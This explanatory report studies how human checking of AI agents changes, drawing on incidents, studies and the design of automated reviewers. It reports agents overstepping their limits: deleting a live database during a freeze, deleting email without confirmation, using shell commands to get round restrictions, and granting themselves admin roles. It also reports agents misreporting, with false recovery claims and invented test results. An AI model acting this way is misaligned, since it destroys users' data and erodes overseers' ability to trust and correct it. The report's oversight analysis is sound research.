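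Whether more errors would get through depends on the second reviewer, whom the experiment did not include. If that reviewer independently catches 37% of the errors that remain, about 49% of all errors are caught under either label. With the tool label, the first manager catches 37% of the errors, and half of the documents get a second review. With the employee label, the first manager catches 30% of the errors, and 72% of the documents get one. The company would lose staff time but catch as many errors. If the second reviewer instead assumes that the first has done the work and catches only 10% of what remains, the total is about 40% with the tool label and 35% with the employee label.

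## What happened at organisations that adopted agents early?

In the best-known accidents with AI agents, the agent could often do the damage without asking, or the prompt didn't show what it was about to do. People rarely clicked past a warning that would have prevented the damage. Familiarity with the agent contributed to some accidents, mainly by influencing how much people let it do. Accounts of ordinary use suggest that the amount of work agents do can also reduce checking, even if nobody becomes complacent.

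### Two deletions without a prompt

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit. He had announced a freeze, which meant that the agent should change nothing without his permission. It still deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then reported that the deletion could not be reversed, but this was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data.

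The freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation. No prompt asked Lemkin to approve the deletion, so reading prompts more closely would not have saved the database. He was still paying attention, since he had been complaining in public that the agent made up data and overwrote his code. But he carried on despite these warnings, which is a little like the normalization of deviance.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on one could not damage the other. It also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. These changes limit what the agent can do and don't depend on users being more careful.

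In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told the open-source agent OpenClaw to confirm with her before acting on her email. As Yan recounts, the agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Yue wrote that she had to run to the computer it was working on.

Yue said she became overconfident because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She had given the agent more access because it had worked well. Her real inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to ask first. She noticed the deletions while they were happening, but her attempts to stop the agent from her phone failed.

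Afterwards the agent saved a rule in its memory file that it must get approval before making such changes. Saving the rule makes the agent less likely to lose it, but nothing forces the agent to follow it.

### Damage and near misses at companies

The closest match to the story of a trusting reviewer comes from DataTalks.Club, an online community that runs free courses. In early 2026 its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code to set up another website on the same cloud servers as the course platform. He wanted to remove some duplicate resources, and the agent proposed a command that destroys every resource listed in a particular file, saying this would be cleaner. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. But the file also covered the course platform, and the command deleted a database with two and a half years of students' work.

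Grigorev was paying attention and could have refused, but he accepted the agent's explanation, so this was more a case of automation bias than of approval fatigue. He wrote that he had relied on the agent too much for this kind of command. His account doesn't show whether he would have been more suspicious a few months earlier. Missing safeguards made the mistake much worse, because the automatic backups he could see disappeared along with the database. Amazon, which hosted the database, found another copy and restored the data about a day later. Grigorev then turned on deletion protection, began testing his backups and stopped letting the agent run infrastructure commands.

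Anthropic describes three near misses among its own staff in its August 2026 announcement about auto mode:

- When an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead.
- In a long session, the agent tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of AI chips.
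- Asked to set up read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

The automated reviewer blocked all three. Nobody had been clicking "approve", so we can't tell from these cases whether a person would have missed the problems. The billing request looks easy to catch if you compare it with the task. The public upload might be harder to catch, because the agent tried it as a fallback after a routine step failed.

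The examples show how much access an agent can have. If an agent can stop training on hundreds of chips, a person or software has to catch the command in time to prevent it. Anthropic doesn't mention whether it later reduced these agents' access. It also chose the examples to promote auto mode, so they don't show what the automated reviewer let through.

### What 290 damage reports can tell us

A larger collection of cases shows a similar pattern. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. The reports cover 13 products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The researchers looked for causes in the AI model, the software that runs it and limits its access, and the user's review. They found more than one cause in many reports.

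| Contributing cause | Reports (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Failure of the software around the model | 218 |
| Mistake by the model | 168 |
| Problem with the user's review | 105 |
| Of these: action was auto-approved | 80 |
| Of these: prompt was uninformative | 31 |

In the 80 auto-approved cases, users saw no prompt that they could have overlooked. Zhong and colleagues explain that people accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session, and they connect it to research on decision fatigue. This is plausible, but they don't report how many of the 80 users had grown tired of prompts, and some may have used auto-approve from their first day.

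In the 31 cases with uninformative prompts, the user saw a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that script. Even a user who read the prompt carefully would have to open the script to see the danger.

The study has no category for people who got a clear prompt and approved it without reading, so it can't show how common inattention was. If the developer at the insurance company had posted about her lost claims data, the researchers would probably have classified her case under uninformative prompts, whether or not she had read the one about "old_exports".

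Many failures happened before any person could have stepped in. In 77 reports, the agent got around a restriction by using a shell command. For example, if a rule stopped its built-in tool from reading a file, the agent could read the file with a text command the rule did not cover. In 38 reports the agent ignored an instruction, and in 28 it lost one when the software condensed a long session, as happened to Yue.

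Some people had weakened a safeguard themselves. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Similarly, people create broad allow-rules for one job and then leave them in place.

### Why the reports can't give a rate

The 80 auto-approved cases are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode. This similarity is weak evidence that auto-approve adds little risk, because the reports cover many products over two years, while the 25% describes one product in 2026. Sessions without prompts may also be longer, or more often run on disposable copies where damage doesn't matter.

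To calculate a rate, researchers would need to know how many actions agents took with and without approval, and how many of each did damage. The reports cover only some of the damage and don't give the total number of actions. If the 80 cases came from a million auto-approved sessions, the reported rate would be 8 in 100,000, but it would be 100 times lower if they came from 100 million.

People also choose what to report, and a wiped drive makes a more striking post than a lost paragraph. Someone who refuses a bad deletion has little reason to post at all, so the collection includes failures of human review but hardly any of its successes. The counts for each product (97 for Claude Code and 37 for Cursor, for example) may reflect how many people use the product and where they complain, since 205 of the 290 reports came from GitHub issues.

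Zhong and colleagues classed only 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm. Another 49 were demonstrated attacks, and 83 were weaknesses that nobody had shown to cause harm. They worked out the labels by hand on 100 reports, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. The study is good evidence of how these failures happen, but not of how often a typical user should expect one.

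### Noticing the damage too late

In the incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell how quickly users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately. This figure is probably too high, since people who never notice damage don't report it. Even users who noticed promptly were often too late. In 40% of the cases where the researchers knew whether recovery was possible, some or all of the data was permanently lost, or there was a leak that couldn't be undone. Backups would have helped with many of the deletions, but not with a leaked password.

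The agents' own accounts were unreliable. In 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% they gave a false account, such as invented test results. Replit's agent also wrongly reported that Lemkin's data was permanently lost.

The original mistake can also come long before the visible damage. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors through 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was about two-thirds of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those runs no agent acted on it.

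In one example, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then waited 81 turns for a reply. A person who looked in halfway through would have seen an agent waiting for an answer, which looks harmless. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have changed the account name back. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs.

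These were all failed attempts at benchmark tasks, and an AI model annotated them. No human reviewed the agents' work, so the results can't show what an attentive person would have caught. But they suggest that a stop button is of limited use to someone who learns of a problem only when it becomes visible.

### A laboratory where checking was the job

Even careful specialists can check the wrong thing. Passi and Singh did fieldwork with a computational biology team that tests coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. The team runs the agents under fixed conditions and examines their results and logs afterwards, rather than watching them work.

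In one task, the agent had to use video data to work out how fast each fruit fly in a group moved with a small light on and off, and then average the results across the group. Its final numbers fell within the team's limits for a correct answer, so it passed. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong" after the team examined the agent's method and found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the average speed.

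The check compared only the final numbers, so it would have missed this shortcut even on the first day. It had not weakened through familiarity. The team found the problem because it was studying how agents work. A scientist who needed only the averages might have stopped at the result.

Another error was even harder to see. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The program runs without errors and the graph still looks plausible, but each label may describe the wrong moment. The lead researcher used quick visual checks to catch other kinds of error. For instance, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if their lines on a graph don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But a graph that is off by one frame can still pass this check.

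The team was testing agents rather than relying on them for everyday research, so its experience can't show how checking changes after months of routine use. It does show that even an alert reviewer needs to know which steps of the method matter.

### Pressure at Gusto and in banks

The payroll software company Gusto is a clearer example of approval fatigue. Anthropic's announcement describes "permission fatigue that was pushing engineers toward bypassing permissions checks entirely". Each action had a check, but the number of prompts was making people less willing to use it. Gusto responded by adopting auto mode. Anthropic doesn't mention any accident at the company before or after the change.

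About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one action that the automated reviewer blocked. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but some blocks may be false alarms, and a session can contain hundreds of actions. We also don't know what Gusto's engineers were approving beforehand, so we can't work out how much protection they had lost. Since this account comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, it would be useful to hear from the engineers whether they were tired of reviewing prompts or just wanted to avoid the delays.

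Bankers have begun to describe something similar. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Ryan Hildebrand of Bankwell Bank says that AI output has become very convincing and adds, "I can see where verification doesn't happen like it should". Wolters Kluwer, which sells software and services to banks, asked 230 US bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety measures. Automation bias came first with 34%, ahead of misaligned incentives with 27%. The interviews and the survey collected opinions about the risk and didn't measure whether anyone had begun to check less.

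### More supervision at Anthropic

The opposite seems to be happening at Anthropic, where managing agents makes up a growing share of employees' work with AI. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) call this "meta-work" in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, and describe it as building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring the systems in which they run. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

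Accounts of the figure differ. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, describes it as 22% of employees' time and dates the rise to the past year. It says Anthropic derived the figure from chat summaries. A share of sessions isn't the same as a share of time, because sessions vary in length and people can also review an agent's work outside them. Outside researchers questioned the framing of Anthropic's report and the motives behind it, while the company was expected to go public soon.

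Even at face value, the rise doesn't contradict the idea that scrutiny is fading, because the amount of agent work grew much faster. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents' working hours overtook employees' for the first time in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. (Bot Mutiny dates the crossover to May.)

A rough calculation shows the effect. Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week and the share of sessions equals the share of working time:

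| | Agent hours per week | Hours of meta-work | Minutes of meta-work per agent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hours equal to employees', 10% meta-work | 40 | 4 | 6 |
| Agent hours six times employees', 22% meta-work | 240 | 8.8 | 2.2 |

The employee now spends more than twice as long managing agents, but only about a third as much time on each hour of agent work. That time per hour may have fallen even more since the spring, because the share of meta-work had probably risen above 10% by then.

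Much of this time isn't spent on checking, either. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) lists activities such as writing specifications for groups of agents, building an agent to sort other agents' requests, and having one agent review another's output. So some of the growth in meta-work is people handing the checking to software.

People could hardly read everything their agents produced. Hochstein quotes the report's estimates of how long a person would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words per minute: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer who read for 40 hours would get through about 9% of it. Much of the output is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read, but people still have to choose what to look at, and the agents give them little help. One engineer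 compared them to children who ask for help opening a juice box as urgently as if they had cut a finger.

Checking can decline in this way without habituation or misplaced trust, because even a newcomer who was suspicious of every agent would face the same 424 hours. Familiarity may still have contributed, and it could explain an earlier change at the company. *How AI is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, a summary of the company's 2025 staff study, reports that human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1, while the number of actions agents took in a row without human input rose from about 10 to 21 in six months. Better agents or a lack of time would produce the same pattern.

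Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions waiting for a person. This does not necessarily mean that people still control every step. The person could have been in a meeting rather than carefully reading the agent's work, and many of the waits may have been for a new instruction rather than an approval.

Anthropic's engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the workforce report. This is the best sign that quality has held up, since code changes per engineer had risen about fivefold since December 2025. If people had been letting through much more bad code, they should eventually have had to remove more of it. But they only remove code when somebody finds a problem, so less scrutiny could also hide faults from this measure. The workforce report's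 main findings don't include a catch rate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* treats how well agents' actions are overseen as something to measure separately.

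## Is checking less a lapse or a sensible adjustment?

Checking an agent less is sensible when checking is more trouble than the damage it would prevent. This is probably true of many test runs and of edits that are easy to undo. Checking less is harder to justify for deletions and other permanent actions, because people rarely have enough evidence that the agent handles them safely. Defenders of checking less focus on how much checking a task deserves, while critics doubt that people who have relied on agents for months can still judge that.

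### How much checking is enough?

Someone with several things to watch can't watch them all constantly, so she will miss some faults even if she divides her attention perfectly. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that proving a person was complacent requires first working out how often she should have looked. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their complaint that the word serves to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the problem may be a badly designed system.

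Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to calculate how often people should check an automated system. They had earlier repeated the 1993 flight simulation by Parasuraman and colleagues, in which people did three tasks at once, and added an eye tracker. The automated routine consistently corrected 87.5% of malfunctions for one group and 56.25% for another, and it switched between the two rates for a third. The group with the constant 87.5% rate caught the fewest of the malfunctions the routine missed and looked at its gauges least.

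The model assumes that a person can make one glance per second and has to share these glances among the three tasks. Each task has a cost, which runs from 1 if she never looks at it to 0 if she looks at nothing else. The best strategy makes the total as small as possible:

total cost = C₁(x) + C₂(y) + C₃(z), where x + y + z ≤ 1

Here x, y and z are the glances per second at the gauges, the steering and the fuel. By this standard, people with the reliable routine divided their attention less efficiently than the others. But they became more efficient over time, and Bagheri and Jamieson conclude that this doesn't fit complacency, which should have made their efficiency decline.

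According to the model, people should look at the gauges equally often whether the routine is good or bad. This seems to be because it measures the percentage of the routine's failures that a person misses, so missing two out of two is as bad as missing twenty out of twenty. A company would care about the number of misses, and the poorer routine left 3.5 times as many malfunctions for a person to catch. If every miss did the same damage, people should have checked its gauges more often. The right amount of checking therefore depends on how much harm a miss does, which the model leaves out.

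### A label or an explanation?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, object to the concept of complacency. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into measurable parts, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant for. For example, someone might say that the developer at the insurance company approved the deletion of "old_exports" because she was complacent, but their evidence for her complacency would be that she approved it.

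Complacency is an easy label to apply to accidents. Aerossurance reports that Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked at accidents and incidents involving track workers since 2005 and identified "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them. Because the label applies to so many cases, it does little to explain any particular one.

The criticism is less fair to the experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues could have found that people missed just as many failures when they had no other tasks, so at least this version of the idea can be disproved. Dekker and Hollnagel would prefer researchers to study what people do rather than guess at their state of mind. A catch rate does measure what people do, although it doesn't show whether they should have been looking.

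The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones suggests asking instead whether the person failed to see a risk, or saw it and accepted it. If the developer didn't know that "old_exports" could hold claims data, she needed better information. If she knew but thought the chance was tiny, her decision to accept the risk may have been reasonable.

Twenty years later, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, defend departures from procedure more broadly. They argue that the way people actually work always differs from what the rule-writers imagined, and that systems keep running because staff adapt. They cite evidence that breaking a rule can be safer than following it, particularly in situations the rule wasn't written for. A rule that someone must read every permission prompt carefully may well be impossible to follow for a whole day.

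But their argument covers only some of the ways people check less. A developer who skims test runs so that she can study deletions is adapting to the situation, but one who approves everything without reading can't be, because she doesn't know what the situation is.

### From approving to intervening

A more specific defence of checking less comes from Anthropic's data, which show that experienced users auto-approve more but also interrupt more. Anthropic argues that oversight depends on "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and that people can do this without approving each action. It advises against rules that would require a person to approve every action, because these would slow work down without necessarily making it safer.

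The agent also helps decide when a person should look. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic concedes that it may not stop at the right moments. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and much less often to seek approval or confirmation before acting (11%).

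Anthropic has also written that people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying close attention. The two claims are compatible if experienced users have replaced a form of checking they did badly with one they do better. To show this, someone would have to count the bad actions that people stop by interrupting, which Anthropic hasn't done. The Decoder drew a less favorable conclusion from the same figures, that experienced users grant more freedom but "don't intervene much more often".

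Interrupting an agent works best when it is slowly going in the wrong direction. The typical Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, which may be long enough to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, but a delete command can finish in under a second. So a developer who stops approving each action and instead interrupts when something looks wrong keeps some protection against a bad plan. She loses most of her protection against a single action that can't be undone, unless she has blocked that kind of action in advance.

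Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to supervise this way because people can test it before release. The shift could be slower or take another form in fields such as law or medicine, where checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it.

### How overseeing agents could wear people down

Mitchell and colleagues give a reason to doubt that people will make this adjustment well. Overseeing an agent requires following what it is doing, judging it critically and knowing the work, and people who rely on agents get less practice at all three. The paper summarizes this as "oversight degrades the overseer". If they are right, a developer's growing confidence in an agent is poor evidence that she can safely check it less, because she would also be noticing fewer of the mistakes that should lower her confidence.

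They also describe how the decline could feed on itself:

1. A tired or detached person approves an action because the agent's explanation reads well.
2. The developer of the agent treats approvals as a sign of success, and uses them to train or evaluate the next version.
3. The next version produces more confident summaries and plans that are easier to skim.
4. People find these harder to question, and approve more.

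This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever a company wants carefully examined, correct actions but measures approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe the loop as potential and don't show that it has occurred. But they cite research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily, which makes the third step plausible.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the user is expected to authorise a plan that is already under way. This is a real difference. They also cite reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but that is weak support because it doesn't show that anyone became worse at catching an agent's mistakes.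 Finally, they argue that agents change faster than people can adapt, which also makes it hard to keep trust calibrated.

Others expect better explanations and logs to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but note that a person needs the same judgement to use an explanation, and may trust a wrong answer more because it came with one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found a hint of this: people accepted wrong answers more confidently with the richer display. Better tools also don't help someone who lacks the skill for the task or has been reviewing for too long.

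The remaining objection is that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They add that some failures are unavoidable in a system flexible enough to serve people who want conflicting things. But it can be sensible to check an imperfect agent less if it is good enough that the next check isn't worth the effort, and they don't address this weaker claim.

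### When does a check pay for itself?

A check pays for itself when the damage it prevents, on average, is greater than what it costs:

*p* × *c* × *L* > *k*

As before, *p* is the share of bad actions and *c* is the catch rate. *L* is the loss when a bad action gets through, and *k* is the cost of one check. Suppose a check takes 20 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour, so *k* is about $0.33, and *L* is $5,000. At the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers, checking saves money on average if more than about 1 in 2,040 actions is bad. At the 5% catch rate of those who saw the dangerous command late in a session, more than about 1 in 750 must be bad.

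Inattention therefore makes checking look less worthwhile. If 1 action in 1,000 is bad, each check prevents $0.68 of damage at the higher catch rate and $0.25 at the lower one. A manager who saw only the $0.25 figure might reasonably drop a check that costs $0.33, but a better check might be available. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers who saw the consequences spelled out refused 76% of bad requests and took about 33 seconds over each decision. A check that matched those results would cost $0.55 and prevent $3.80 of damage. Reviewers at work would probably do worse, because half of the requests the volunteers saw were malicious, compared with the 1 in 1,000 assumed here.

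A quick glance can also be worth it. If skimming takes two seconds and catches 5% of bad actions, it costs about $0.03 and is worthwhile when more than 1 in 7,500 actions is bad. So skimming is not worth it mainly when the prompt takes up time however little she reads, for example because it interrupts other work.

The size of the loss matters even more. The table keeps the cost at $0.33 and the catch rate at 13.6%.

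| Loss from a bad action | Checking pays if more than |
|---|---|
| $5 | 1 in 2 actions is bad |
| $500 | 1 in 204 |
| $5,000 | 1 in 2,040 |
| $500,000 | 1 in 204,000 |

A developer whose agent works on a disposable copy of the code could stop approving its edits even if a third of them were wrong. If the agent can reach the only copy of last quarter's claims data, she should keep checking its deletions even if it almost never makes a mistake. A person who adjusts sensibly will therefore check some actions much less often and others almost as often as before.

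This calculation leaves out several things. If a backup or a later review would prevent half of the damage anyway, the threshold in the $5,000 case rises to 1 in 1,020. Refusing a harmless action wastes time, which adds to the cost of checking. Inspection can also deter people from doing bad work. *A Note on Strategic Sampling in Agencies* studies cases where deterrence is the main purpose and shows how to weigh the gains from extra sampling against its cost. An agent's honest mistakes presumably don't depend on whether someone will check, but an attacker exploiting the agent may well prefer actions that nobody reads.

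### What a clean record can't rule out

To use the sum, the developer needs to know *p*, and she will usually judge it from experience. Suppose her agent has completed 500 actions without a fault. The highest fault rate that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, is the one at which a faultless run of 500 would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^500 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.6%

The record rules out only fault rates above about 0.6%, or 1 in 167. If the true rate were that high, a check that catches 13.6% of faults would prevent about $4 of damage on average, twelve times its cost. The rate could also be zero. She would need about 6,100 faultless actions, or roughly three months of work at 100 a day, to show that it is below 1 in 2,040.

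Even this assumes that she would have noticed every fault. If she notices 13.6% of them and the rest never come to light, 500 actions with no known fault rule out only fault rates above 4.4%. If she notices 5%, the limit is about 12%. Some faults are discovered later, as a deleted database tends to be, so the real limit lies somewhere between these higher figures and the one that assumes she notices every fault.

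In Bagheri and Jamieson's simulation, a malfunction that a participant missed disappeared after ten seconds, and nobody told the participant about it. Someone who missed nearly every malfunction would have had much the same experience as someone whose automated routine never failed. Agents can make this worse when they conceal a failure, because a reviewer who accepts the agent's report counts the failure as another success.

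People often rely on far fewer than 500 actions. In May 2015, a team of track workers near Doncaster walked back from their work site without incident while trains were still running. They assumed they could do the same after lunch, and had a near miss. A single safe walk is weak evidence of safety, since a walk with a 50% chance of a near miss goes well half the time.

A company can rule out much lower fault rates than any one employee can, because it can pool their records. If 200 developers each see agents complete 500 actions without a fault, their combined record rules out fault rates above about 1 in 33,000, provided that someone would have noticed and recorded any faults. That record could justify dropping checks on a whole class of low-stakes actions, even though no single developer has seen enough to do so.

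### Why past success may not carry over

The calculation also assumes that the next action resembles the previous ones, which may not be true after a model update. Mitchell and colleagues cite a finding that training models to reason better also made them more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned. So a new version can be better overall but worse at something a developer had stopped checking. If the vendor updates the agent every few months, she may never collect 6,100 actions from one version.

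New tasks are a problem even when the model stays the same. Suppose 480 of the 500 faultless actions were test runs and 20 were deletions. Twenty faultless deletions rule out only fault rates above about 14%, and she can learn little from the test runs about whether the agent can recognise files that matter. Summer Yue ran into this when she moved her agent from a test inbox to her real one.

Hostile inputs are different because the fault rate depends on what an attacker chooses to do, so a record without attacks is little help in predicting the first one. Attackers may also adapt to how people check. A developer may have gone six months without checking her agent's requests to read web pages, with no harm done. An attacker who can guess this habit has more reason to hide an instruction in a web page.

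### Telling an adjustment from a lapse

A drop in effort per review could be either a lapse or a sensible adjustment, although Yu and colleagues treated it as a sign of habituation. Checking catches fewer mistakes when the agent makes fewer, so someone who rightly believes that the agent has improved should spend less time checking. Yu and colleagues also considered whether a growing backlog had pushed reviewers towards approval, but found almost no link between how long a pull request waited and whether reviewers approved it.

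The two views make different predictions about when people check less and what makes them start again.

| Observation | Sensible adjustment | Lapse |
|---|---|---|
| Which checks people drop | Mostly cheap, reversible actions | Dangerous actions too |
| After an update or on a new kind of task | Checking increases for a while | Checking stays low |
| After news of a relevant fault | Checking of similar actions increases | Little or brief change |
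| If the agent gets worse | Checking increases | Checking stays low |
| Total damage that gets through | Stays small relative to the time saved | Grows beyond the time saved |

The evidence is mixed. Practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they took extra care with risky requests, which is consistent with a sensible adjustment. Wu and colleagues found a link between knowing of an incident and approving without close review, which fits a lapse better. The flight simulations also gave mixed results. A consistently poor routine did not keep people alert in the 1993 simulation, but in Bagheri and Jamieson's version, people glanced at such a routine more often than at a reliable one.

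To test directly whether people adjust their checking to an agent's reliability, researchers could change the reliability without telling them. For example, they could double the share of bad deletions for half of the developers after a month, in an environment where the deletions do no real harm. But a developer can only respond to faults she notices. If 1% of prompts are bad and she catches 13.6% of them, she will notice between one and two faults in 1,000 prompts, and if the share doubles to 2%, between two and three. She could be trying hard to adjust and still be unable to tell that the share had doubled.

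## Does it help to ask people fewer questions and let software check the rest?

When a command is clearly dangerous, software stops it far more often than people who answer every permission prompt do. Software does much worse when the user's request doesn't make clear what the agent may touch, and those are the cases where asking the user would help most. There is little evidence that people become more careful just because they get fewer prompts, so it matters a lot which questions they still have to answer.

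### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, most actions never reach a person. Anthropic sorts actions into three groups. Actions that only read or search files run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, because the user can inspect and undo them later with version control. Shell commands, web requests and anything outside the project go to the automated reviewer, a separate AI model.

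The automated reviewer works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is tuned to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model considers the action again, this time reasoning step by step. On 10,000 real actions by agents at Anthropic, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. The second stage also lets through a few dangerous actions that the first would have blocked.

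The automated reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or its tools' results. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because an attacker may have hidden instructions in them. At the insurance company, the developer could have believed the agent's note that "old_exports" held leftovers, but the reviewer would have had only her request to fix the tests and a command to delete a directory. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session among the actions the reviewer blocks by default.

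When the automated reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and either looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. Auto mode also ignores allow-rules that would let the agent run any code, such as a rule allowing all Python commands, because dangerous commands could otherwise skip the check.

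OpenAI's Codex has a similar feature. Codex works inside a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside it. OpenAI keeps the two roles apart because an agent that is trying to finish a task may treat an approval as one more obstacle. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the feature changes who reviews the requests without giving Codex any new permissions.

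### The same commands, judged by software and by people

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the 1,053 dangerous commands from its study of paid testers. It published the totals and the two counts where software and people disagreed, which are enough to calculate the other counts.

| | People refused | People approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
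| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone had a catch rate of 89.0%. Adding the human decisions, so that a command counts as caught if either the software or the person objects, raises that only to 89.6% (943 commands).

People refused 14.6% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. The commands that the software missed were probably harder for people to recognise too, so a human check on top of the software added even less than one would expect from the testers' overall catch rate.

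But these people answered every prompt, and the project wasn't theirs, so the result doesn't show what people could add if they answered only a few prompts about their own work.

### Would people do better if they got fewer prompts?

It should help, because a larger share of the actions people review would be dangerous. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode missed 17% of real actions in which an agent had overstepped, and blocked 0.4% of harmless ones. At those rates, it would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. If a person reviewed only these 48, one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand if she reviewed them all. The research on rare targets suggests that she would be more willing to refuse an action, and she would also have more time for each decision.

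However, she would never see the two dangerous actions that the software allowed. She would mostly be releasing harmless actions that it had blocked by mistake. To catch dangerous actions that the software misses, she needs to be asked about some actions regardless of what it decides. Claude Code users can set this up with an ask-rule, which forces a prompt even in auto mode.

Turan's model in *Oversight Has a Capacity* shows how prompts could use up a person's attention. The reviewer handles the first *C* requests perfectly, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%:

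reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Here *n* is the number of requests so far. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every bad action up to the 25th request, 60% at the 45th and 20% from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, chosen mostly because they were hard to judge. Software scored each action's risk and sent those that scored above a threshold to the reviewer.

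| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In the model, an attacker can also get a malicious action past the reviewer by hiding it among routine ones. When the software asked the reviewer about 88% of routine actions, hiding the malicious one among 50 routine actions worked 40% of the time. When it asked about 26%, the attack never worked with fewer than about 100 routine actions.

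These results are simulated, and Turan assumed the shape of the decline rather than measuring it in people. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer is perfect, but Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. If reviewers at work are similar, keeping them fresh would only bring their catch rate back to about 17%.

Yan's experiment is the closest test with real people, and it found no benefit from fewer prompts. One group of 34 people answered all 18 prompts. For another group of 44, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and left the person to decide on the other ten, including all seven that nobody had asked for. The second group approved those seven actions 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the first group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone. But people didn't become noticeably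 more suspicious when most of their prompts were worth refusing.

### Rules written in advance

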